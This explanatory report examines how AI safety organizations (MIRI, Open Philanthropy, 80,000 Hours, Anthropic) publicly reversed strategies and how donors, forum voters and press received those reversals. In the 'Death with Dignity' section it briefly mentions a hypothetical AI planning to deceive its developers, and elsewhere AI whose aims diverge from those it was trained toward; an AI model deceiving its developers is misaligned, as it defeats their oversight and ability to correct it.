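# Public strategy reversals by AI safety organizations and how they were received

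## What is a public strategy reversal, and how can its reception be judged?

A public strategy reversal is an organization's announcement that it has given up a plan, a piece of advice or a promise it used to stand by. Companies and governments make such announcements too, but they matter more in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, because few outsiders can check whether a plan for preventing a catastrophe is working. Donors, job-seekers and legislators mostly have to rely on an organization's judgement and its word. When the organization admits that it got something important wrong, they have reason to trust its judgement less but its honesty more.

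### Four organizations and two forums

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by individual donors and a few grantmakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up AI development and shifted its focus to the dangers of AI in 2005, according to Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*. Until about 2022, its staff mostly did alignment research, technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They now address policymakers and the general public. Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that their objective is to convince major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI.

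Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's past funders, finds and recommends grants for very rich donors. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion to causes from malaria vaccines to AI safety. It used the new name to try to attract other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

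80,000 Hours uses articles, one-on-one coaching and a job board to advise people who want their work to do a lot of good. According to its *Our donors*, it had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving.

Unlike the other organizations in this report, Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one of the few, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general AI models. It depends on money from investors and sales of its Claude models. The report includes Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of safeguards for training and releasing models, which it has presented to governments and rivals as an example since September 2023.

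The four organizations are linked through funding and staff. Moskovitz's fortune funds Open Philanthropy and, through it, much of 80,000 Hours. In early 2026 he also gave MIRI $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, who used to direct AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI.

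Much of the overlap comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to work out how to help others as much as possible, and then to do it. doc.surf's *Effective altruism* traces the movement to several communities that began to merge in the late 2000s. One formed around GiveWell, another around 80,000 Hours and a sister group that asks people to pledge part of their income, and another around MIRI and LessWrong, a discussion site about clear reasoning that became a main venue for arguments about AI. The movement's own site, the EA Forum, is small. *CEA is growing again* counts 11,318 users who logged in during 2024 and 11,419 in 2025. Readers on both LessWrong and the EA Forum vote on posts and comments, and the net score is called karma.

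### What counts as a reversal

In an open reversal, an organization names its earlier position in a published statement and says that it has dropped or changed it. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) is a clear case. In it, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research from then on.

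An unannounced revision is a change of practice or text that an organization makes without saying that its earlier position was different. Around June 2024, 80,000 Hours limited its OpenAI job listings to roles directly in safety or security. EA Forum readers learned this on 3 July, when Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, mentioned it in a reply to a critic. The change need not be sinister, since job boards drop listings all the time, but someone who had taken one of the other jobs a year earlier had no notice that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI.

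Anthropic's record falls somewhere in between. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, dated from September 2023 to July 2026. For most of the recent ones, Anthropic also posts a redline, a copy with every altered word marked, so a patient reader can find each change. But a redline doesn't show whether the company thinks the old wording was a mistake. The changelog also has no redline for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, which Anthropic explained in a long post instead.

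A change of emphasis, in which an organization does more of one thing without disowning the rest, is easy to confuse with a reversal. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025) announced that new effort would go toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), while existing articles on other problems would stay up. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (80,000 Hours, 2026) is harder to classify. It announced an end to listings for mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI had advanced faster than the writer expected. The writer thus concedes a poor forecast, but not that the old listings were bad advice when people read them.

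A change of staff may accompany a reversal without being one. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes Bourgon's move to the top job as coinciding with the new strategy. An appointment notice doesn't show whether the board chose a new leader because it wanted a new strategy or the strategy changed because of the new leader.

It also matters what the organization is taking back. MIRI gave up a belief about what works, and the wasted years mostly hurt MIRI and its donors. When an organization takes back advice, other people have already acted on it. Someone who took a job because 80,000 Hours recommended it has already spent the time, and has perhaps built career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more useful) in the wrong place. Taking back a promise is more serious still, because others may have relied on it when deciding what to do. Anthropic had committed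 to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first.

The damage to credibility, meaning other people's willingness to rely on an organization, ought to differ accordingly. Dropping a mistaken belief mainly raises doubts about competence, and saying so plainly may even help a reputation for honesty. A dropped promise raises doubts about honesty, unless the organization had always said when the promise would lapse. Anthropic's old policy did contain an escape clause, in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that many people nonetheless took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. (Experimenters have tested some of these expectations about admitting error on members of the public.)

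A report on each case should establish the earlier position, the new one, what triggered the change, who had argued for it before, how long it took, and what the organization admitted. All of these are harder to establish than they sound. Organizations describe their own triggers, and they have an interest in how those triggers are described. Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous tests of what its models could do, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too demanding for one company to manage alone, whereas The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. The two accounts overlap, since safeguards are hard to manage alone partly because rivals might not adopt them. The length of a change depends on which date one counts from. MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its research to late 2020 and its turn to public work to 2023, but it did not announce the change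 in full until January 2024.

| Date | Organization | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Grant to OpenAI |
| Late 2020 | MIRI | Begins to scale back research |
| 2023 | MIRI | Begins turn to policy and communications |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| January 2024 | MIRI | Announces new strategy |
| 29 May 2024 | MIRI | Publishes communications strategy |
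| About June 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Narrows its OpenAI listings |
| 3 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Discloses the narrower listings |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Policy version 2.0 |
| 20 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Announces focus on AGI |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Policy version 3.0, without the pause commitment |
| July 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Narrows job board further toward AI |

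### Reading the reaction

Votes are the most convenient sign of how people received a reversal, but they are easy to misread, partly because the EA Forum and LessWrong give some voters more weight than others. EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists an ordinary vote as worth one point, or two from a user with 1,000 karma, and a "strong" vote as worth 1 to 16 points depending on the voter's karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* lists the same numbers. Thirty users with 10,000 karma each can therefore raise a post's score by 270 points with strong votes, as can 270 newcomers with one ordinary vote each.

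Heavy voters are also unrepresentative of readers. According to *Revisiting the karma system*, they tend to be the most active users and so, probably, the most committed effective altruists. Forum users disagree about whether this is a flaw. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user defends the system, arguing that high karma goes with good taste in forum content. Another thinks it rewards people who match the forum's tone, and a third shows how a few strong votes can hide a comment that most voters liked. Comparing scores across years is also risky. *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025) reports that use of the site fell steadily from early 2023 through 2024, so the same score may reflect a larger share of readers in one year than in another.

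One exchange under Bourgon's announcement shows how much a person can read into these numbers. A commenter accused MIRI of having been "deceptively dignified" in its earlier messaging. The comment's karma went well below zero, but it drew more agreement than disagreement on the forum's separate agreement vote. The commenter, who had by then apologized for the tone, concluded that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's honesty as trusted it. Another user found that confusing, because the people they had talked to usually thought MIRI was candid, whether or not they liked it. Neither had anything like a survey to support their impression. Comments at least include reasons, and those under the post ranged from praise for MIRI's humility to a prediction that the new strategy would fail politically and scare people off technical research.

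Donations seem to be stronger evidence because they cost the donor money, but a few large donors can dominate the total. About 350 people gave $1.8 million to MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first since 2019, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), and soon afterwards Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much. A total that includes his gift mostly reflects his opinion. The number of donors is more useful. Of the $1.8 million, 155 returning donors gave 62% and 195 new donors gave the rest, so MIRI had kept some of its old supporters and gained new ones, though these figures don't show how many it had lost. A slump in cryptocurrency, which has made some of MIRI's past donors rich, may also have reduced the amount raised.

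Votes on a critical post can be a poor guide to an organization's later donations. On 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had broken promises about safety and used secretive agreements to keep former staff from criticizing it, and that 80,000 Hours should stop sending it talent. The post, which prompted Barnes's disclosure, reached 266 points. Three months later, Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours General Support (October 2024)* recorded a grant of $6.6 million. An earlier version of the donors' page listed around £30.9 million received by May 2024, and comparing it with the later version shows that roughly another £14 million came in over the next 20 months.

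The inference fails because the voters and the donors are mostly different people. Even if each of the 266 points came from a different reader, those readers would be about 2% of the users who logged in that year, while a single grantmaker supplies a large part of the budget. An upvote on a criticism also doesn't necessarily mean agreement with it. Barnes's reply, which defended the remaining OpenAI listings, got 97 points, and Raemon's answer to Barnes got 87. Some readers presumably upvoted because they wanted the argument to continue.

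The donations also don't prove that the criticism cost 80,000 Hours nothing. Its donor page lists only those who have given more than £25,000, so many smaller donors could have stopped giving without the page showing it. And nobody can observe what 80,000 Hours would have raised if Raemon had never posted.

Hiring is similarly incomplete evidence of how a reversal was received. *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (2026) reports a staff of 50 and plans to hire more, so the organization evidently had enough money and recruits to grow after its turn to AI. But people who disliked the turn may not have applied. Departures can be more informative if the people leaving are free to talk. Raemon guessed that the first group of safety researchers to quit OpenAI had mostly signed agreements not to criticize it, in which case their silence is very weak evidence of what they thought.

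Press coverage gives a fair idea of what the wider public heard, but not of what it believed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thought The Wall Street Journal's headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", left a lot out but wasn't wrong. He reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely took the harsher view that Anthropic had broken its word. By contrast, Williams and Freund had a "rather negative" first reaction but came to see the new policy more favorably as they studied it. First-day reactions may not last, and they can shift in either direction.

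Access to policymakers is probably the sign of a good reception that MIRI now cares about most, but outsiders can verify very little of it. MIRI (2025) reports that its conversations with policymakers became more productive over the year, and that several members of the US Congress said its leaders' 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had influenced their thinking. Both claims come from a fundraising appeal, and politicians often say such things to authors out of politeness. Bourgon's invitation to testify before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons is easier to check. MIRI adds that it remains to be seen how much of this will lead to action.

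### The cases nobody hears about

All of these signs depend on somebody noticing a change. If an organization changes course without announcing it, there is no post to vote on, and an organization that closes stops publishing fundraising results. The tighter OpenAI listings became known only because Raemon complained in public and Barnes answered candidly. Outsiders can miss early warnings too. The critic who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* had privately messaged 80,000 Hours staff about its OpenAI and Anthropic listings nine months earlier, which outsiders know only because the critic later published the message. Others may have sent similar messages without publishing them, so it is hard to say who first urged any of these changes.

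This selection probably makes open reversals look safer than they are, because all four organizations had the means to survive one and did. At the end of 2024, MIRI still held about $16 million, enough for roughly two years of work, while it waited to learn whether its old donors would fund the new strategy. A group with three months of cash might have kept quiet, or announced its reversal and then shut down. Unannounced revisions may well look riskier than they are, since outsiders tend to hear of one when a critic is already angry and don't hear of the ones that bothered nobody.

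## Why did MIRI say that its own research had failed?

In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the research its leaders had been most excited about had largely failed. It had abandoned a plan once before. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI to build an AI, but he later decided that this AI would have killed everyone. He went on to write about that mistake in detail, and critics of his more recent forecasts still link to his account.

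### The founding mistake

In MIRI's early years, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky thought it was safe to hurry to build superintelligence. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that he used to believe any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do.

He had argued, roughly, that if life has meaning, a clever enough machine will discover that meaning and act on it, and that if life has none, it makes no difference what the machine does, so that case can be ignored. By 2008 he thought his mistake was taking "right" to mean "supported by an argument that would compel any mind at all". He had never justified that definition, and a machine could understand every human argument for kindness and still have no motive to be kind.

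He gave up this view in stages. By 2001 he accepted that designers might have to build good behavior into an AI, but he treated this as a backup in case life turned out to be meaningless. He still planned to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He later thought that conceding the point gradually had made things worse, because each concession gave him time to find a new justification for the old plan.

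In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he finally gave up his old view because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designed the human brain without foresight. His story needed a third thing, a physical effect with no mind behind it that forced a particular outcome. He noticed that all three narrow the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The definition does not involve wisdom or goodness. An optimization process steers toward whatever target it has, and a more powerful one reaches its target more reliably. He looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

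In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he looked back at that design in late 2002 and saw how badly he had gone wrong. He decided to stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI.

The dates are less certain than the rest of the story. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure of the order of events or even the year, and one commenter remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts the shift to alignment at around 2003, two years before the date Longterm Wiki gives. Whichever date is right, MIRI had changed direction years before Yudkowsky published his full confession, which presumably made it easier for him to be blunt about the abandoned plan.

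The first readers asked what Yudkowsky's confession implied about his next plan. A commenter called Cormac, writing under the essay, asked how far Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac found it odd that someone so open about his mistakes still wrote "in the style of someone who's never once before admitted a failure". Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later worked at DeepMind, thought MIRI would probably finish too late to matter, because it was one small group among many, was attempting a harder version of the problem than its rivals, and was ruling out many of their methods. Yudkowsky answered that safety was part of designing an AI and couldn't be added afterward, and that he had learned to distrust people who worried mainly about somebody else winning.

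### A replacement for machine learning

MIRI's first research agenda, published in 2014 under the name agent foundations, was mostly mathematical. The standard theory of decision-making treats the decision-maker as standing outside the world it acts on, like a player looking down at a Go board. A real AI would be part of its world, much smaller than that world, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI wanted a theory that covered this case. One of its best-known results, logical induction, shows how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

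In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, called the aim of its research "deconfusion". Nobody at MIRI expected engineers to build logical induction into a product. Soares wrote that at ten he could only talk nonsense about infinity, as could the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he could think about it clearly because other people had since done the hard work. He thought people were still as confused about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming an AI at a task" as mathematicians had been about infinity in 1700.

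In 2017, MIRI added a second line of research while continuing the first, as it told donors in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). The new work built on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had started an earlier version around 2015. Its most ambitious part was a search for what Soares later called new foundations for "alignable" AI, meaning AI that people can reliably direct toward a goal they choose.

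The old foundations were gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, measure how far its outputs are from what they want, adjust each number slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this many times. The finished system may work very well, but nobody chose how it works inside. Soares compared this with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, yet it produced people who want ice cream, video games and birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a capable AI whose aims only partly matched the ones its developers rewarded.

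MIRI therefore looked for another low-level way to build powerful optimizers, one as widely applicable as gradient descent but easy to understand and aim from the start. It didn't expect to compete on speed or cost, and Soares admitted that its algorithms would not be able to recognize pictures of cats anytime soon. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and they ran experiments on some of the deeper alignment problems.

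The aim was still deconfusion, and Soares warned that anyone bored by logical induction would probably be bored by the new work too. MIRI had mainly changed its methods. Agent foundations had depended on a rare type of mathematician. The new researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed them up, and it began hiring such engineers. In November 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

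### Research behind closed doors

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

His most distinctive reason was that knowing how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful ones, and that it was very hard to tell in advance whether it would. He compared MIRI's work to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating that keeps track of the largest possible rounding error. It doesn't make computers any faster, so an inventor could publish it without worry. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though it looks just as harmless because nobody can sort photographs with it alone. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own results would resemble.

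He also thought that privacy helped people think. Researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported that their brainstorming went further at closed retreats. He believed outsiders weren't missing much, because MIRI's results were still at a stage like Michael Faraday's notebooks of experiments on electricity, which most scientists didn't need to read until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

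Some of this is persuasive, though the evidence that people think better in private came from the researchers' own impressions. Soares acknowledged that working in private would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce the scientific feedback it got, and give donors less to judge it by. He planned to work on the recruiting problem and expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. MIRI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, stayed and gave $4.38 million in 2020. LessWrong users took the news calmly. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), which shared the update there, drew twelve comments, and the most upvoted one was about the value of focus.

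From then on, outsiders had to follow the project largely through MIRI's general descriptions of its progress. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year" in which research had "continued apace". In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. In December 2020, it said the project had largely failed.

A donor who wondered in 2019 whether "steady progress" was a fair description had no code, theorem or failed experiment from the project to examine. Publishing the work might not have helped much, since Soares had written in 2018 that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. But other researchers could at least have criticized the arguments. Because only the people who had proposed the idea evaluated it, nobody else knew enough to warn them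 sooner or to tell them that they were quitting too early.

### The December 2020 admission

MIRI (2020) announced this in a year-end update by Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer. He quoted a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep putting their main efforts into it. Soares reported only that the two people who had led the project no longer expected it to work. He didn't report a proof that the approach was impossible or an experiment that had shown it to fail.

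Soares was unsure why the research had failed. MIRI might have carried out the idea badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, and a few of them kept trying to rescue the project. Others left or moved to new experiments.

Time was a large part of the decision. Soares thought that alignment researchers had to finish before anyone built an AI as capable as people, so a promising approach was no use if it moved too slowly. Legg had given a similar warning twelve years earlier, but he expected MIRI to lose a race to build AI, while Soares worried about running out of time to make it safe. MIRI had no replacement ready. It said it was regrouping and might host a wider mix of approaches or commit to an entirely new one.

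Outsiders have good reason to believe that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope, since MIRI had nothing obvious to gain by announcing it. They have much less evidence about whether the two were right to lose hope. The update contained no technical account of what MIRI had tried, so another group could not use it to continue the theoretical work or learn which mistakes to avoid.

MIRI also broke the news more mildly in its newsletter than on LessWrong. Its LessWrong summary led with Soares's words about failure. In the newsletter, MIRI wrote that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling the work back. Both versions are accurate, but a supporter who read only the newsletter could easily have missed how serious the news was.

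MIRI had given up on the main project it began in 2017, but several other programs, most of them also private, carried on. Some readers wrongly thought that it had written off all of its research. MIRI's favorites among the work it published in 2020 were Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames, by Scott Garrabrant, describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one can consider. Both address the kind of question that agent foundations researchers had been studying since 2014.

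The confusion appeared on LessWrong, where one user thought the update meant MIRI was dropping its approach to agent foundations and looking for something totally new. A MIRI employee replied that the organization was scaling back only the newer work. The user had meant "agent foundations" loosely, as any attempt to understand agency from the ground up, while the employee meant the specific agenda. Because most of the research was hidden, readers had little besides these labels to tell one program from another.

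Yudkowsky's later remarks made the misreading more tempting. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked him how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were in charge, and he first answered, "I don't know." MIRI did not give its verdict on alignment research in general until January 2024, three years after Soares's much narrower statement.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that he didn't expect anyone else to. Even if researchers found signs that an AI was planning to deceive its developers, he expected managers to continue, because the signs would be ambiguous and competitors would be close behind. When survival is that unlikely, doubling the chance of it adds little to it in absolute terms, and people may lose the will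 to try. He suggested that they aim instead to increase "dignity", which he defined as humanity's log odds of survival, because they could still make progress on that.

If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 33% to 50%. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so any action that definitely improves humanity's chances also adds dignity. Using log odds only changes how big the improvement looks. The proposal is thus mainly a way of staying motivated, and it leaves the goal more or less unchanged.

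Much of the rest is advice on how to behave when things look hopeless. Yudkowsky told readers not to plan around a comforting assumption just because they would be doomed without it. He thought people who allow themselves one such assumption tend to add others, until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also told them not to lie about how much hope there was, and not to do anything drastic and unethical. He didn't believe such acts would work, and he thought people would need to trust one another to use any real opportunity that turned up.

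Near the end, Yudkowsky explains that he wants to leave an easy way out for people who might panic. An imagined reader then asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" he answers, but he adds that it might be a preview of what he would need to say if matters ever got that desperate. When the reader asks which it is, he tells them to work out what is true.

Readers disagreed about how to interpret the post. One asked, "completely seriously", what LessWrong users could do to help with MIRI's new strategy. Another complained that MIRI's leaders should explain how Yudkowsky's writing related to their actual plans. A MIRI employee then posted a long reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares had approved. The employee said that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes, and that the pessimism was sincere. In the employee's account, the talk of dignity was not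 really a strategy but a frame of mind that Yudkowsky found useful and recommended to others. The employee added that MIRI had neither given up on reducing the danger nor told its researchers what to believe.

The employee added that in a survey on AI risk about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of a bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people may not be typical of the whole staff, but their answers show that not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Deep pessimism was not new at MIRI, since in 2014 Soares had reportedly put the chance of making advanced AI safe enough at only 5%.

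The reply clarified what the post meant, but not what MIRI was going to do. Sixteen months after announcing that it was regrouping, MIRI still hadn't published a new plan, and the employee agreed that a strategy post was overdue. Not knowing MIRI's real strategy made it easier for readers to take the joke about a new one literally.

### Despair and candor

The post drew more than 500 comments. The top comment began with an obscenity and called the idea "tantamount to giving up". Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted that the odds were terrible and that people should try to improve the log odds, but found the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing. His title comes from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game.

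The post also distressed some readers. One wrote that it had brought them to tears. Another said that it had almost single-handedly caused months of bad mental health problems for them and, they thought, for many others. But at least two commenters decided to work on alignment themselves because the post had convinced them that they couldn't leave it to the experts. The thread doesn't show which reaction was more common.

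A MIRI employee apologized to the reader who had described the months of distress, and agreed that Yudkowsky shouldn't have presented the post as an April Fools' piece. But the employee defended the post's substance, arguing that people should be as free to publish a high estimate of the danger as a low one, since both are claims about the world. The employee also argued that a norm against alarming estimates would push people to hide what they believed.

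Other readers praised the post for its honesty, including one who expected it to harm some people psychologically. A MIRI employee also liked the push to talk candidly, though a colleague's praise counts for less. One user wasn't sure that "candid" was the right word, because it had taken them a long time to work out whether these were Yudkowsky's real views. That objection seems fair, since an admission is weaker evidence of honesty if readers have to ask whether the writer means it. Soares's 2020 statement was much drier and left no such doubt.

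Commenters also disagreed about what MIRI's failure implied for everyone else. One reasoned that because Yudkowsky was very clever, had started out optimistic and had thought hard about the problem for many years, his loss of hope meant that most of the obvious approaches wouldn't work. This gives the failure too much weight. Soares himself couldn't say whether the fault lay with the theory or with MIRI's execution, and bad execution would reveal little about alignment. MIRI was also trying to replace gradient descent, so its failure is some evidence that a replacement is hard to find, but hardly any about whether people can make systems trained by gradient descent safe.

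MIRI's leaders were just as gloomy about those systems, for separate reasons. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed most other approaches without explaining why, which left the people working on them feeling "hung out to dry". Two months later, Yudkowsky set out his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he worried that they would have to get it right on the first attempt that mattered. He pointed out that researchers built neural networks around a complicated and fragile function for decades before they settled on a very simple one that works much better, and he didn't expect anyone to have that long with alignment.

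Some researchers have since become more hopeful about ordinary methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, who runs a research program for the British government's ARIA agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. The debate is now about the kind of system that MIRI had hoped to replace.

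The failure did more to revive doubts about Yudkowsky's own judgement. In June 2022, Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and that people should consider this before adopting his view of the danger. The essay links to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky's 2008 confession, so some of the evidence against him came from his own writing. Critics would have had less to quote if he had dropped the same beliefs quietly. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either defend his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky more explicitly or leave it out.

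## Why did MIRI turn to public communication, and what followed?

Three years after giving up on its main research project, MIRI announced that it would instead try to persuade governments to stop anyone from building AI smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive a few months earlier, explained why in January 2024 in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

### Two reasons for one decision

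Bourgon thought that AI as capable as people might be only a few years away. In a fall 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median guess was nine years. He doubted that anyone would solve alignment before such AI arrived. In his view, the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and most researchers were working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty. He argued that they would get more time only through a halt, which governments would have to act together to impose on every company.

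MIRI's leaders had long known about this option but had not pursued it, because an international ban looked so hard to negotiate and enforce that even alignment research seemed more promising.

They changed their minds in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. That March, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Bourgon was one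 of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking them to estimate the chance of doomsday.

Bourgon now put policy first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until scientists understood it far better. Communications came second, mainly to support the policy work, and research third. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI would ask them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

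Bourgon gave two triggers, less hope in research and more hope in politics, and neither looks sufficient by itself. After MIRI lost faith in its own project in 2020, it did not start lobbying but spent two years looking for better plans, supporting research on a smaller scale and writing up its views.

There is weaker evidence that the political opening alone would not have been enough. One MIRI employee wrote under the update that without the premise that researchers wouldn't solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention", but that is only one person's view. If its research had been thriving, MIRI might still have hired some publicists in 2023, but it would have had little reason to make research its lowest priority. The triggers also overlap, since GPT-4 alarmed the public and also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made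 them think that researchers had even less time.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's real strength beyond the short term. She also expected more from persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, ideally with experimental evidence, than from regulation within the next three years. MIRI still employed alignment researchers, but its two most influential thinkers, Yudkowsky and Soares, no longer thought people should attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. According to another footnote, they believed people should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

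### Bluntness as a plan

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained how it would try to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development. She expected legislators to bargain, as they usually do, and weaken a strong safety bill unless they really understood that this kind of AI would kill everyone, "including their children". She thought a milder message couldn't work because it would never bring anyone to that understanding.

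Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and save up credibility, but she turned the advice down. She wrote that plenty of other organizations were already taking that approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something weaker in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI, but expected it to keep its reputation for straight talk.

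Duleba wanted to reach policymakers, the advisers they trust (particularly in national security) and ordinary voters. She also wanted to keep arguing with technical experts, since only they could hold MIRI to a high standard. She planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a longer online reference for the details. MIRI would not invest in protests or in demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, which other groups were already working on. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time was already a bottleneck, and Duleba hoped to find another spokesperson.

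### New teams, and the researchers who left

Soares had become president when Bourgon replaced him as chief executive. MIRI hired writers for its communications team, which had grown to about seven people by the end of 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. It also started a Technical Governance Team to work out how a halt might operate, for example how inspectors could check what a country's AI chips were doing. That team began with Thiergart and one colleague and planned to reach five to eight people by the end of 2024.

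In January, Bourgon had written that MIRI was continuing its alignment programs and expanding its research team. But by the end of June, the Agent Foundations team, the mathematicians behind some of MIRI's best-known results, had left. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group whose money MIRI would handle, but decided against both.

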